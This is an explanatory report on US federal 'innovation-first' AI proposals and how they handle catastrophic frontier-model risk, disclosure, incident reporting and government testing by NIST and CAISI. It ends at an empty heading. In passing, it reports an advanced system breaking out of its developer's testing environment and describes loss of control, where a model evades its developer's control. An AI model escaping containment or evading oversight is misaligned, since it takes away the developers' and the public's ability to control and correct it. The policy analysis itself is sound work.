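# Frontier AI safety and transparency in innovation-first US federal proposals

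## What are innovation-first AI proposals, and what would a frontier safeguard be?

Innovation-first AI proposals, also called "light-touch" proposals, are plans for US national rules that put faster AI development ahead of new restrictions. The White House, members of Congress and AI companies have proposed several since 2025. Most would preempt, or override, some state AI laws, and most rely on existing agencies and voluntary standards where rival plans would create binding duties. Catastrophic harm from the most capable models is one of many subjects the plans cover, along with child protection, copyright, data centers and job training.

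### Frontier models and the dangers in the bills

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A statute needs something measurable, so legislators usually count the computing operations that go into training. In the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, the line is more than 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. (The printed bill has "10✖26", which taken literally is 260. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the exponent right.)

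The threshold measures how much computing a developer used, which is only a rough proxy for capability. Because training methods keep getting more efficient, a future model could be as dangerous as today's largest and still fall below the threshold. The bill would require the official in charge to take these efficiency gains into account when reviewing the threshold, but would allow the official only to raise it.

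American legislators largely agree on which harms to cover. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine state, international and company schemes, found that all the state bills it examined cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and serious crimes with minimal human control. Most also cover loss of control over the AI. The FRONTIER Act groups these harms into three dangers.

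One is help with weapons or cyberattacks, where a model helps somebody develop a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon with assistance that is not publicly available. Another is harmful autonomous conduct, where the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The last is loss of control, where the model evades the control of its developer or user. Cyberattacks appear twice because a person may carry them out with a model's help or the model may act alone.

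Developers describe much the same worries. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal framework, lists cyber offense, biological misuse and autonomy among its concerns. Events in 2026 made these dangers less hypothetical. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which by CSIS's account could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. In July, Rep. Erin Houchin said that one of the country's most advanced systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

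"Catastrophic" also has a threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Ten thousand separate frauds of $1 million each would not meet the definition, even though they would cost $10 billion in total. The bill also excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and cases where the model did not materially contribute. CSIS notes that European rules are broader and include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

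### A ladder of safeguards

Six measures that a government can take against these dangers recur in the American debate, and they are listed here from weakest to strongest.

1. Voluntary standards. An agency publishes guidance on how to test or secure a model; in the United States this is usually the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate. Guidance can give developers a common method, but it cannot make them use it.
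2. Voluntary testing. A developer lets government experts examine a model, usually before release, and the American testers are the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They can find dangers that the developer missed, but the developer may refuse the test or ignore the result.
3. Mandatory disclosure. The law makes a developer publish its safety framework, meaning its account of how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks, and a transparency report on each new model. Outsiders can then compare a company's promises with its conduct, but publication does not make a weak plan any stronger.
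4. Mandatory incident reporting. A developer must tell the government, by a deadline, about a critical safety incident such as loss of control or the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Officials can learn of failures that a company would rather keep quiet, though only after the failure has happened.
5. Independent audit. An outside body with access to internal records checks the developer's claims. It can expose false or incomplete ones, but it cannot by itself compel a repair.
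6. Government power to restrict a model. An official can suspend or limit a model's development, use or release. This can stop a dangerous model against its developer's wishes, but only if somebody tells the official about the danger in time.

The rungs depend on one another. Compulsory testing, for instance, does not by itself create a power to restrict. OpenAI's proposal would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on that proposal, points out that the evaluator could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. How much the test constrains developers would then depend largely on how many staff CAISI has.

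"Audit" can also mean two different things. An auditor may check whether a company followed its own safety framework, or whether the framework was good enough to begin with. A company with a weak framework could pass the first kind of audit every year. The FRONTIER Act provides for both kinds, with an annual compliance audit for large developers and continuing assessment of the very largest by an independent verification organization, a licensed private body that judges whether the safeguards are adequate.

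Advocates of stricter rules tend to argue that weaker safeguards fail without stronger ones. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its co-signers wrote that companies' voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards alongside it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that audits are difficult in practice because no independent private market for them exists yet. The group would have the government conduct audits at first and gradually hand the work over to approved private firms. It also wants a clearly defined procedure for prohibiting, restricting or pausing a model's deployment in the most serious cases.

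State legislators have so far settled on safeguards around the middle of the range in strictness. CSIS found that every state bill it compared called for published safety frameworks, but that the bills disagreed on mandatory outside evaluation. Illinois requires it, while legislators in California and New York removed it from their final texts. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York omit that requirement.

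### What makes a proposal innovation-first

The clearest example of an innovation-first proposal is the National Policy Framework, the legislative recommendations that the White House sent to Congress on March 20, 2026. The law firm Steptoe lists seven objectives in it, including preempting burdensome state AI laws and ensuring American dominance in AI. The White House asked Congress to use existing regulators instead of creating a new federal AI body. Under the framework, states could no longer regulate AI development but would keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and consumer protection.

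As a working definition based on this and similar plans, an innovation-first proposal treats faster development as the main goal, leaves oversight to existing agencies, prefers voluntary standards to new binding rules, and usually replaces at least some state law with a national rule. Such proposals stay mostly on the two lowest rungs of the ladder.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act falls outside the definition, though its name makes it sound like part of the same program. According to Steptoe, it would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers, require bias audits and give people new rights to sue. Its preemption is also narrower.

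Proponents of innovation-first plans give three main reasons for them, the most prominent being competition with China. CSIS describes an administration focused on winning a global AI race, particularly against China, that sees burdensome regulation as an obstacle to remove.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that many in the industry want preemption so that they don't have to comply with a patchwork of state rules. The White House adds an argument with constitutional overtones, calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

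The remaining reason is the danger of regulating too early. Rules written while a technology is changing fast may fit it badly within a year or two, and companies may hold back from useful work to avoid falling under them. CSIS reports federal concern about overregulation and its "chilling effects" on AI development.

These reasons do not all support the same policy. The patchwork argument supports a single national rule, whether strict or lenient. It is also weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills on many subjects, but CSIS found that the frontier bills share most of their core duties and differ mainly in definitions, scope and details such as reporting deadlines. The case for leniency has to rest on the other two reasons, and the dispute over those is largely a factual one about how much a given duty would slow a developer down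 and how soon the dangers will arrive.

The FRONTIER Act is a borderline case because it has the aims and preemption of an innovation-first plan but imposes binding duties on developers. Its sponsors present it as pro-innovation. In the release from Obernolte's office, he says that regulation must keep pace "without undermining American innovation", and the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan, promises protection "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". The bill would also stop states from imposing their own new duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to the summary from Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it, every frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents, and each violation could cost up to $1 million per day. The Secretary of Commerce could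 suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Orders, recommendations, drafts, bills and laws

News reports often call all of these documents "frameworks", which hides large differences in legal force.

An executive order is a written instruction from the President to federal agencies. It takes effect without a vote in Congress, but it cannot by itself repeal a state law, and a later president can revoke it. In a December 2025 order, President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told two of his advisers to prepare a proposal for Congress. Their proposal, the National Policy Framework of March 2026, is a legislative recommendation, a non-binding statement of what the White House would like Congress to enact.

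A discussion draft is text that legislators circulate for comment before formally filing a bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), from Obernolte and Trahan, is labeled "discussion draft" at the top and leaves the bill number and statement of purpose blank. An introduced bill has a number and goes to a committee. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the FRONTIER Act became H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026 and went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. An introduced bill has the support of at least one member of Congress, but its introduction is little evidence that it will pass.

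A statement about "the Obernolte–Trahan bill" may be true of only one version, because the text changed between June and July. The FRONTIER Act, the July bill, grew out of the June draft of the Great American AI Act in seven weeks. The June draft defined a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner. The July bill lowers the revenue threshold to $50 million and adds a second test, at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the June draft would have had the director of CAISI license the independent verifiers. The July bill gives that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

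A bill becomes law when both chambers pass the same text and the President signs it or Congress overrides a veto. Few AI bills get that far. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated on June 16, 2026, shows only one enacted law among dozens of bills. That law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, deals with sexual images published without the subject's consent and does not address frontier safety.

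### The proposals by date

The main federal proposals run as follows, with a few documents from outside the innovation-first camp.

- Mid-2025: Congress debates and then drops a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act.
- July 2025: The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan.
- December 11, 2025: President Trump signs the executive order "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence".
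- February 26, 2026: Date of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an introduced bill.
- March 20, 2026: The White House releases the National Policy Framework.
- June 2, 2026: OpenAI publishes its blueprint for a federal framework.
- June 4, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act becomes public as a discussion draft, with a three-year preemption of state laws, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
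- June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary government access to frontier models before release.
- July 23, 2026: Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- August 2026: The White House completes the voluntary testing procedure under Executive Order 14409.
- November 19, 2026: Trahan releases a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text still to come, according to Targeted News Service.
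- November 19, 2026: Three House members publish an outline for a separate bill, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

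## What do the light-touch frameworks say about catastrophic risk?

Between May 2025 and March 2026, the White House and Republicans in Congress released five main innovation-first texts: a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, the AI Action Plan, a legislative framework from Senator Ted Cruz, the executive order of December 11, 2025, and the National Policy Framework. Cruz's framework came with a bill, the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations.

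None of these texts would require frontier developers in general to publish a safety framework or report a critical safety incident. The Action Plan names some catastrophic risks and assigns federal agencies to study them. The SANDBOX Act sets a deadline for reporting incidents, but only for companies that hold a waiver.

| Text | Does it name catastrophic risk? | Must developers disclose? | Must developers report incidents? | Who would act on a danger? |
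|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws (May 2025) | No | No | No | Nobody new, and states could not enforce AI laws |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Yes: cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction | No | No; agencies would improve their own response plans | Agencies would evaluate models, with no new power to restrict them |
| Cruz framework (September 2025) | No; its risks are scams, deepfakes and eugenics | No | No | Existing regulators and courts |
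| SANDBOX Act (September 2025) | Not by name; "health and safety risk" includes death | Only waiver applicants and holders | Only waiver holders, within 72 hours | The White House science office could revoke the waiver |
| Executive order (December 2025) | No | No; a federal agency would consider a standard | No; the same standard might cover reporting | Nobody new; its task force sues over state laws |
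| National Policy Framework (March 2026) | Indirectly, as "national security considerations" | No | No | National security agencies would make plans |

### The moratorium on state AI laws

The moratorium was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it on May 13, 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. The full House then passed the bill 215 to 214, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*.

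For ten years, the ban would have stopped state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. It also covered AI systems and automated decision systems. States could still have passed AI laws, but they would have had little reason to. The Senate's June 5 version made a similar ten-year pause a condition of federal broadband money.

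The same section of the bill also covered the Commerce Department's computers. According to the *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*, its purposes were to replace the department's old business systems with commercial AI, make the department more efficient, and improve its cybersecurity. So the only danger for which the section offered a federal remedy was an attack on the department's own IT.

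Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) warned that the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would create a "regulatory vacuum", because Congress would remove state safeguards without replacing them with federal ones. According to the Washington Examiner, the moratorium was meant to lead to a uniform federal framework, and pausing state law could be a first step toward one. But the pause would have taken effect even if Congress never wrote federal rules, and it would have spanned several generations of frontier models.

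The moratorium would mainly have affected frontier safety laws that did not exist yet. California enacted its frontier safety law, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025, a few months after Congress dropped the moratorium. If the moratorium had passed, California probably could not have enforced the law.

### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, weeks after the moratorium failed, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan opens by describing a race for global dominance, and many of its recommendations concern building, adopting and exporting AI. Its last two headings address risks. One calls for the government to be "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models", and the other is "Invest in Biosecurity".

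The plan is the most specific of the five texts about what might go wrong. The White House accepts in it that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors named the same weapons a year later. Loss of control gets less attention, appearing mainly in a recommendation to fund research on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), control and robustness.

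AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, classifies the plan as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. That is a fair description of its frontier safety measures. CAISI would lead evaluations of frontier models in partnership with their developers, which depends on the developers agreeing to take part. Researchers at IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, note that agencies would also monitor foreign frontier projects that might matter for national security. The plan does not require American developers to show the government what they are building.

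Under the heading "Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response", the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* describes agencies revising their own playbooks for handling incidents, with the officials involved consulting CAISI and senior privacy staff. This would give an agency a better idea of whom to contact if an AI system on a federal network failed, but a private developer that lost control of a model in its own laboratory would still have no duty to report it.

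The proposal still has some value. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at IAPS, welcomed the prospect of "incident visibility and response infrastructure", and a government that receives reports needs people who know what to do with them. The plan would strengthen the government's ability to handle reports but leave reporting voluntary.

The White House was more willing to impose requirements in biosecurity. The plan recommends requiring federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. It also calls for enforcement rather than relying on voluntary assurances from suppliers and laboratories.

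There is a reasonable case for requiring checks when people buy physical materials. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from a model still needs those materials, and a check on the purchase works whichever model they used, including a foreign or openly downloadable one. But it does nothing about cyberattacks or loss of control, which may involve no physical purchase.

### Senator Cruz's framework and the SANDBOX Act

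Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. About 37 percent of the Senate's AI bills in this Congress fall under its jurisdiction, according to Kraus (2026) in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, so what Cruz leaves off his list may not get far in the Senate.

Cruz released the framework on September 10, 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, describes a light-touch strategy that would also protect against "emerging risks". These are scams and fraud, especially against older people, sexual deepfakes of schoolchildren, and AI-driven eugenics. None of the headings Kraus quotes concerns weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure or loss of control.

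Cruz did use the word "existential" that day, but about competition with China. In his opening statement at a hearing, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, he called the race "existential to the future of the American economy" and to American values. He also called his list a starting point, not an exhaustive one.

The SANDBOX Act, which he introduced the same day, goes further on risk than the framework does. Its text is in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025). A company that wants a waiver must describe the reasonably foreseeable risks of waiving each regulation, explain how it would reduce them, and argue that the benefits outweigh them. The description has to cover three kinds of risk:

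- Health and safety: a risk likely to cause death, bodily harm or a substantial adverse effect on someone's health.
- Economic damage: likely "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer".
- Unfair or deceptive trade practices, as federal consumer law already defines them.

Once it has the waiver, the company must report any incident that harms a consumer's health or safety, causes economic damage, or amounts to an unfair or deceptive practice. The report must reach the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the relevant agencies within 72 hours of the incident. The company must also file periodic reports on adverse incidents and unforeseen risks, and publicly warn consumers that a product under test may expose them to the risks the agency identified.

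The 72-hour rule is stricter in one respect than the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A waiver holder would have to report an injury to one person. But the rule applies only after harm has happened. If thieves copied a model's weights, or a model got out of its testing environment and staff shut it down before it did any damage, the rule would probably not apply, because no consumer would have suffered an injury or a loss. Critical safety incident reports are most useful for events like these, because there may still be time to prevent the harm. A near miss might appear in a periodic report as an unforeseen risk, but possibly months later.

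The larger limitation is that these duties apply only to companies that receive a waiver, and a company needs one only if a federal regulation blocks what it wants to do. Kraus gives examples of rules that businesses want relaxed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to requiring lenders to explain why they refused someone credit, since some AI models are hard to explain. Another group points to transport rules that assume a human driver.

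A bank that gets the credit rule waived would have to describe the risks to borrowers and report any harm they suffer. The company that trained the bank's AI model would have no obligations to the government under the Act unless it had asked for its own waiver. A frontier developer would have little safety-related reason to ask for one, because no federal regulation requires it to test a model for weapons risks or publish a safety framework.

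If a waiver holder broke its agreement and didn't fix the problem after being given at least 30 days to do so, the science office could revoke the waiver. The company would then have to follow the ordinary regulation again. This might take a product off the market if the regulation forbids it, but it wouldn't give the office a general power to stop a dangerous model.

### The December 2025 order and its disclosure standard

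Of the five texts, only the executive order of December 11, 2025 raises the possibility of a national disclosure rule for AI models, and it deals mainly with other issues. In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump objects to state laws because they create a patchwork, because some push "ideological bias" into models, and because some reach beyond state borders. He wants a future national framework to protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities. The order does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

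Section 6 directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to start a formal inquiry into a national disclosure standard for AI. The inquiry would consider whether the agency should set rules on what AI developers report and disclose about their models. If the FCC adopted such a standard, it would override conflicting state laws.

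The order doesn't specify anything else about the standard, including which developers would have to report, what they would have to disclose, whether the disclosures would be public, or how quickly an incident report would be due. An FCC standard could in principle have required developers to report stolen model weights within a day, or it could have required only a short description of each product while still overriding stricter state laws.

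Another part of the order, Section 4, is in some tension with the idea. It requires the Secretary of Commerce to list "onerous" state AI laws, which must include laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The First Amendment also binds the federal government, so if a state's demand for safety information is unconstitutional compelled speech, a similar federal demand would face much the same objection.

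The Commerce list also controls the timing, because the FCC's 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes it. The list was due on March 11, 2026. On April 24, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that Commerce had neither completed nor announced it, so the 90 days had not begun. FedScoop reported that FCC chairman Brendan Carr had already said, after the order came out, that the agency would open a proceeding, adding "We're open-minded on where that goes".

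Seven months later, there was still no real standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on November 29, lists an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement as the year's main attempts to override state AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed the statement. The FTC says it concerns state laws that would make AI models alter their "truthful outputs". It addresses accuracy and bias, and would not lead to reports on dangerous capabilities.

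If the FCC had gone ahead, it would have faced a challenge to its authority. An executive order cannot give an agency power that Congress withheld, and the law firm ZwillGen expected any agency attempt at preemption to end up in court.

Opponents had already organized around a separate FCC inquiry into barriers to building wired networks, in which the agency asked about state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and two other groups argued that Congress had given the FCC no jurisdiction over such laws. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* describes a similar filing, in which the attorneys general contend that their states' AI laws have nothing to do with telecommunications networks. Their objection would apply at least as strongly to a rule about frontier models.

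### The National Policy Framework's sentence on frontier models

The December order also called for legislative recommendations, which the White House delivered as the National Policy Framework of March 20, 2026. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, says the document goes beyond the earlier strategies by asking Congress to pass specific kinds of law. ZwillGen's *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026) describes it as a brief, high-level document that turns the administration's policy into a request to Congress.

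The White House's request to Congress addresses frontier models in one sentence. The full text, in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), places that sentence in the section on American communities, between recommendations on scams that target older people and grants for small businesses. The White House writes that Congress should ensure that national security agencies have "sufficient technical capacity to understand frontier AI model capabilities" and any related "national security considerations". The agencies should also make plans to "mitigate potential concerns", including by consulting frontier developers.

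The sentence treats frontier models as posing a distinct problem, which neither the moratorium nor Cruz's framework did. An agency that took it seriously would hire people who can test models, and would prepare for what they might find. But the Framework retreats from the Action Plan's specific wording, replacing cyberattacks and biological weapons with "considerations" and "concerns". The sentence also has agencies make plans but gives them no new power to carry out those plans against a developer's wishes.

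The developers' role is to be consulted, but the sentence itself does not specify what happens if a developer declines or answers only some of the questions.

### Why understanding is different from disclosure

Both kinds of duty are meant to inform people who can act on knowledge of a model's dangers. They differ in who has to provide that information, and so in who is at fault when those people aren't informed.

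Suppose a developer's own testers find, a month before release, that a new model gives a beginner serious help in making a pathogen. A disclosure law would require the developer to include that risk in its transparency report. If the developer left it out, it would be breaking the law, and the government could seek a penalty.

Under the Framework's recommendation, a national security agency would employ skilled biologists and computer scientists. They might find the same danger by testing the model, if the developer let them, or by using it after release as any customer could. If the developer kept quiet about the danger, it would break no rule that the Framework proposes, and the agency might not know to ask. At worst, the agency would have fallen short of its own duty, and Congress could respond by summoning its head to a hearing or changing its budget.

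A security agency's skill cannot fully make up for missing access, because some of the most important facts about a frontier model exist only inside the company. These include internal test results, the behavior of unreleased models, and thefts or failures that the company has dealt with privately. What the agency does learn may well stay secret, while researchers, customers and state officials can all read a published framework.

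Disclosure alone has the opposite weakness, because a developer can publish a long report that nobody in government is able to assess. Some judgments about weapons also depend on classified knowledge that the developer doesn't have, so only government experts can tell whether a model's answer would really help someone build a weapon. The Framework asks for a capable agency, but an agency with no right to information would also leave a large gap.

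The Framework's first section would have Congress require AI services that minors are likely to use to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The Framework has no equivalent requirement for frontier developers and catastrophic risk. Congress might still conclude that no agency can have "sufficient" capacity to understand frontier models without compulsory access to them, and write that access into law. But the White House also asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the provision on minors shows that it can be explicit when it wants something from companies.

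### The reasons against a new regulator

The Framework says Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It recommends relying on existing regulators with subject-matter expertise and on industry-led standards. The White House places this advice in a section on removing barriers to innovation and speeding up deployment.

Expertise is the strongest part of this case. Aviation and medical regulators know more about aircraft, drugs and medical devices than a new AI agency would. For AI in a cockpit or a hospital, adding a general AI regulator might slow decisions by involving a second set of officials. The argument is much weaker for a frontier model before release, when it has no particular use and belongs to no sector. The Framework assigns frontier models to national security agencies, which don't usually write safety rules for commercial software.

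Cruz's reason is that existing law already covers AI. "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI," he told the September hearing, and noted that judges were already applying consumer protection, contract, negligence and copyright law to AI cases. This argument works well for fraud, which is a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses.

Relying on the courts works less well for catastrophic risk, because courts mostly deal with harm after it has happened, and if a model escapes its developer's control there may be no criminal to prosecute. The prospect of a negligence suit can still make a developer careful beforehand. But the Framework asks that states not "penalize" developers for a third party's unlawful use of a model. If courts read that request broadly, it would weaken the incentive to be careful, since a terrorist's use of a model is a third party's unlawful use.

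Unpredictable rules are another concern in the light-touch frameworks. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, list caution about vague standards and open-ended liability among the Framework's main features. In the Framework itself, that warning appears in the section on children and concerns standards for permissible content. Applied to frontier rules, it would count against a broad duty to be "safe", but hardly at all against a duty to publish a document or to report a theft by a fixed deadline.

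The frameworks also object that regulation would slow the US in its race with China. Trump's December order adds that a patchwork of rules is especially hard on start-ups. In a 2024 op-ed, Cruz and former Senator Phil Gramm drew a lesson from the 1990s, crediting President Clinton's hands-off approach to the early internet with extraordinary growth.

Kraus grants that the internet argument has merit but finds the history more mixed. The Clinton administration brought an antitrust case against Microsoft, and Congress passed a children's online privacy law in the same years. Cruz also blames heavy regulation for Europe's lack of large technology companies, but most of the major European rules came after the large American companies were already dominant.

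Kraus does cite some evidence on Cruz's side. In a 2025 survey for a trade association, 59 percent of small European technology firms developing AI said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44 percent of American ones. But these are small companies describing regulation in general, so their answers are weak evidence of how much a disclosure duty would burden the few firms that train frontier models.

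Even if all these reasons are sound, they apply only to creating a new agency that writes rules. Congress could put a duty to disclose in a statute and have an existing department enforce it. The December order came close to this when it sent the question of a disclosure standard to the FCC, an existing agency.

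## How does voluntary testing by NIST and CAISI work?

Much of the work the White House would leave to existing agencies falls to NIST and CAISI, the small testing center inside NIST. Neither can give developers orders, but legislators, judges and customers can give NIST's guidance some force, and developers sometimes fix problems CAISI finds.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, at the request of Congress. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" means deciding who in an organization is responsible for AI risks, and "map" means working out where a system will operate and whom it could harm. "Measure" means testing for those harms, and "manage" means deciding what to do about the results. A 2024 companion document on generative AI lists twelve risks, including easier access to information about chemical,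 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

NIST's framework sets no limit on acceptable risk, so two developers could follow every step, find the same weakness in their models, and make opposite decisions about release.

The framework is voluntary, but a customer can require it in a contract. In cybersecurity, the Pentagon already uses contracts to make defense contractors that handle sensitive information follow a NIST security publication. NIST says CAISI also has an agreement to help the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, evaluate AI models before agencies buy them. This kind of pressure works only on developers that want to sell to the government.

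In a negligence case, a plaintiff can also cite the framework as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, and a developer that followed it can cite it in defense. The judge or jury doesn't have to accept either argument.

State legislators have gone further by writing NIST's work into statutes. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act offers a defense to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with the latest version of the generative AI companion or another recognized framework. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, which is a weaker duty than having to meet a particular standard.

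A state law that refers to the "latest version" of NIST's framework also gives the federal administration some influence over what that law requires. In the AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. Those edits have little to do with weapons or cyberattacks, but later edits could strengthen or weaken the parts that address those risks.

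### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced at a summit in Britain in November 2023. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* lists an initial budget of $10 million and names Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The center would stay inside NIST, which announced that CAISI would be industry's "primary point of contact" within the U.S. government (NIST, 2025).

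In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That was largely right about the testing, since the agreements with developers survived, but the stated aims changed. CAISI's mission now includes assessing foreign AI systems for hidden access routes and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

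The center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name reflects President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "SI", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* The agreements and bills from before the change all use the older name, CAISI.

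Under the current mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, staff are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These examples do not include loss of control, one of the three dangers in the FRONTIER Act.

### Money, staff and leadership

Congress provided at least $55 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement allots up to $10 million of that to CAISI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget.

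In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the administration proposes raising the agency's AI funding from $56 million to $73 million and its AI positions from 93 to 127, while cutting NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. The AI budget line covers all of NIST's research and standards work on AI, and the summary table has no separate figure for CAISI. If NIST counts CAISI's staff under that line, they number well under 93.

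The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* that no existing federal institution has the scale, flexibility and technical depth to do what the administration wants. FAS proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new national laboratory for AI that would build on CAISI's expertise.

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the department hired one and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and he still held both jobs in November.

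By then the White House was taking a larger part in running the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan for three of the center's senior officials to move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

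Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that the technology industry dislikes. Supporters think that closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money, and both groups could be right.

CAISI is easy to reorganize because it has no statute of its own. The Commerce Department created and renamed it by administrative decision, Congress funds it through NIST's annual budget, and developers give it access to unreleased models under agreements.

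### A test from start to finish

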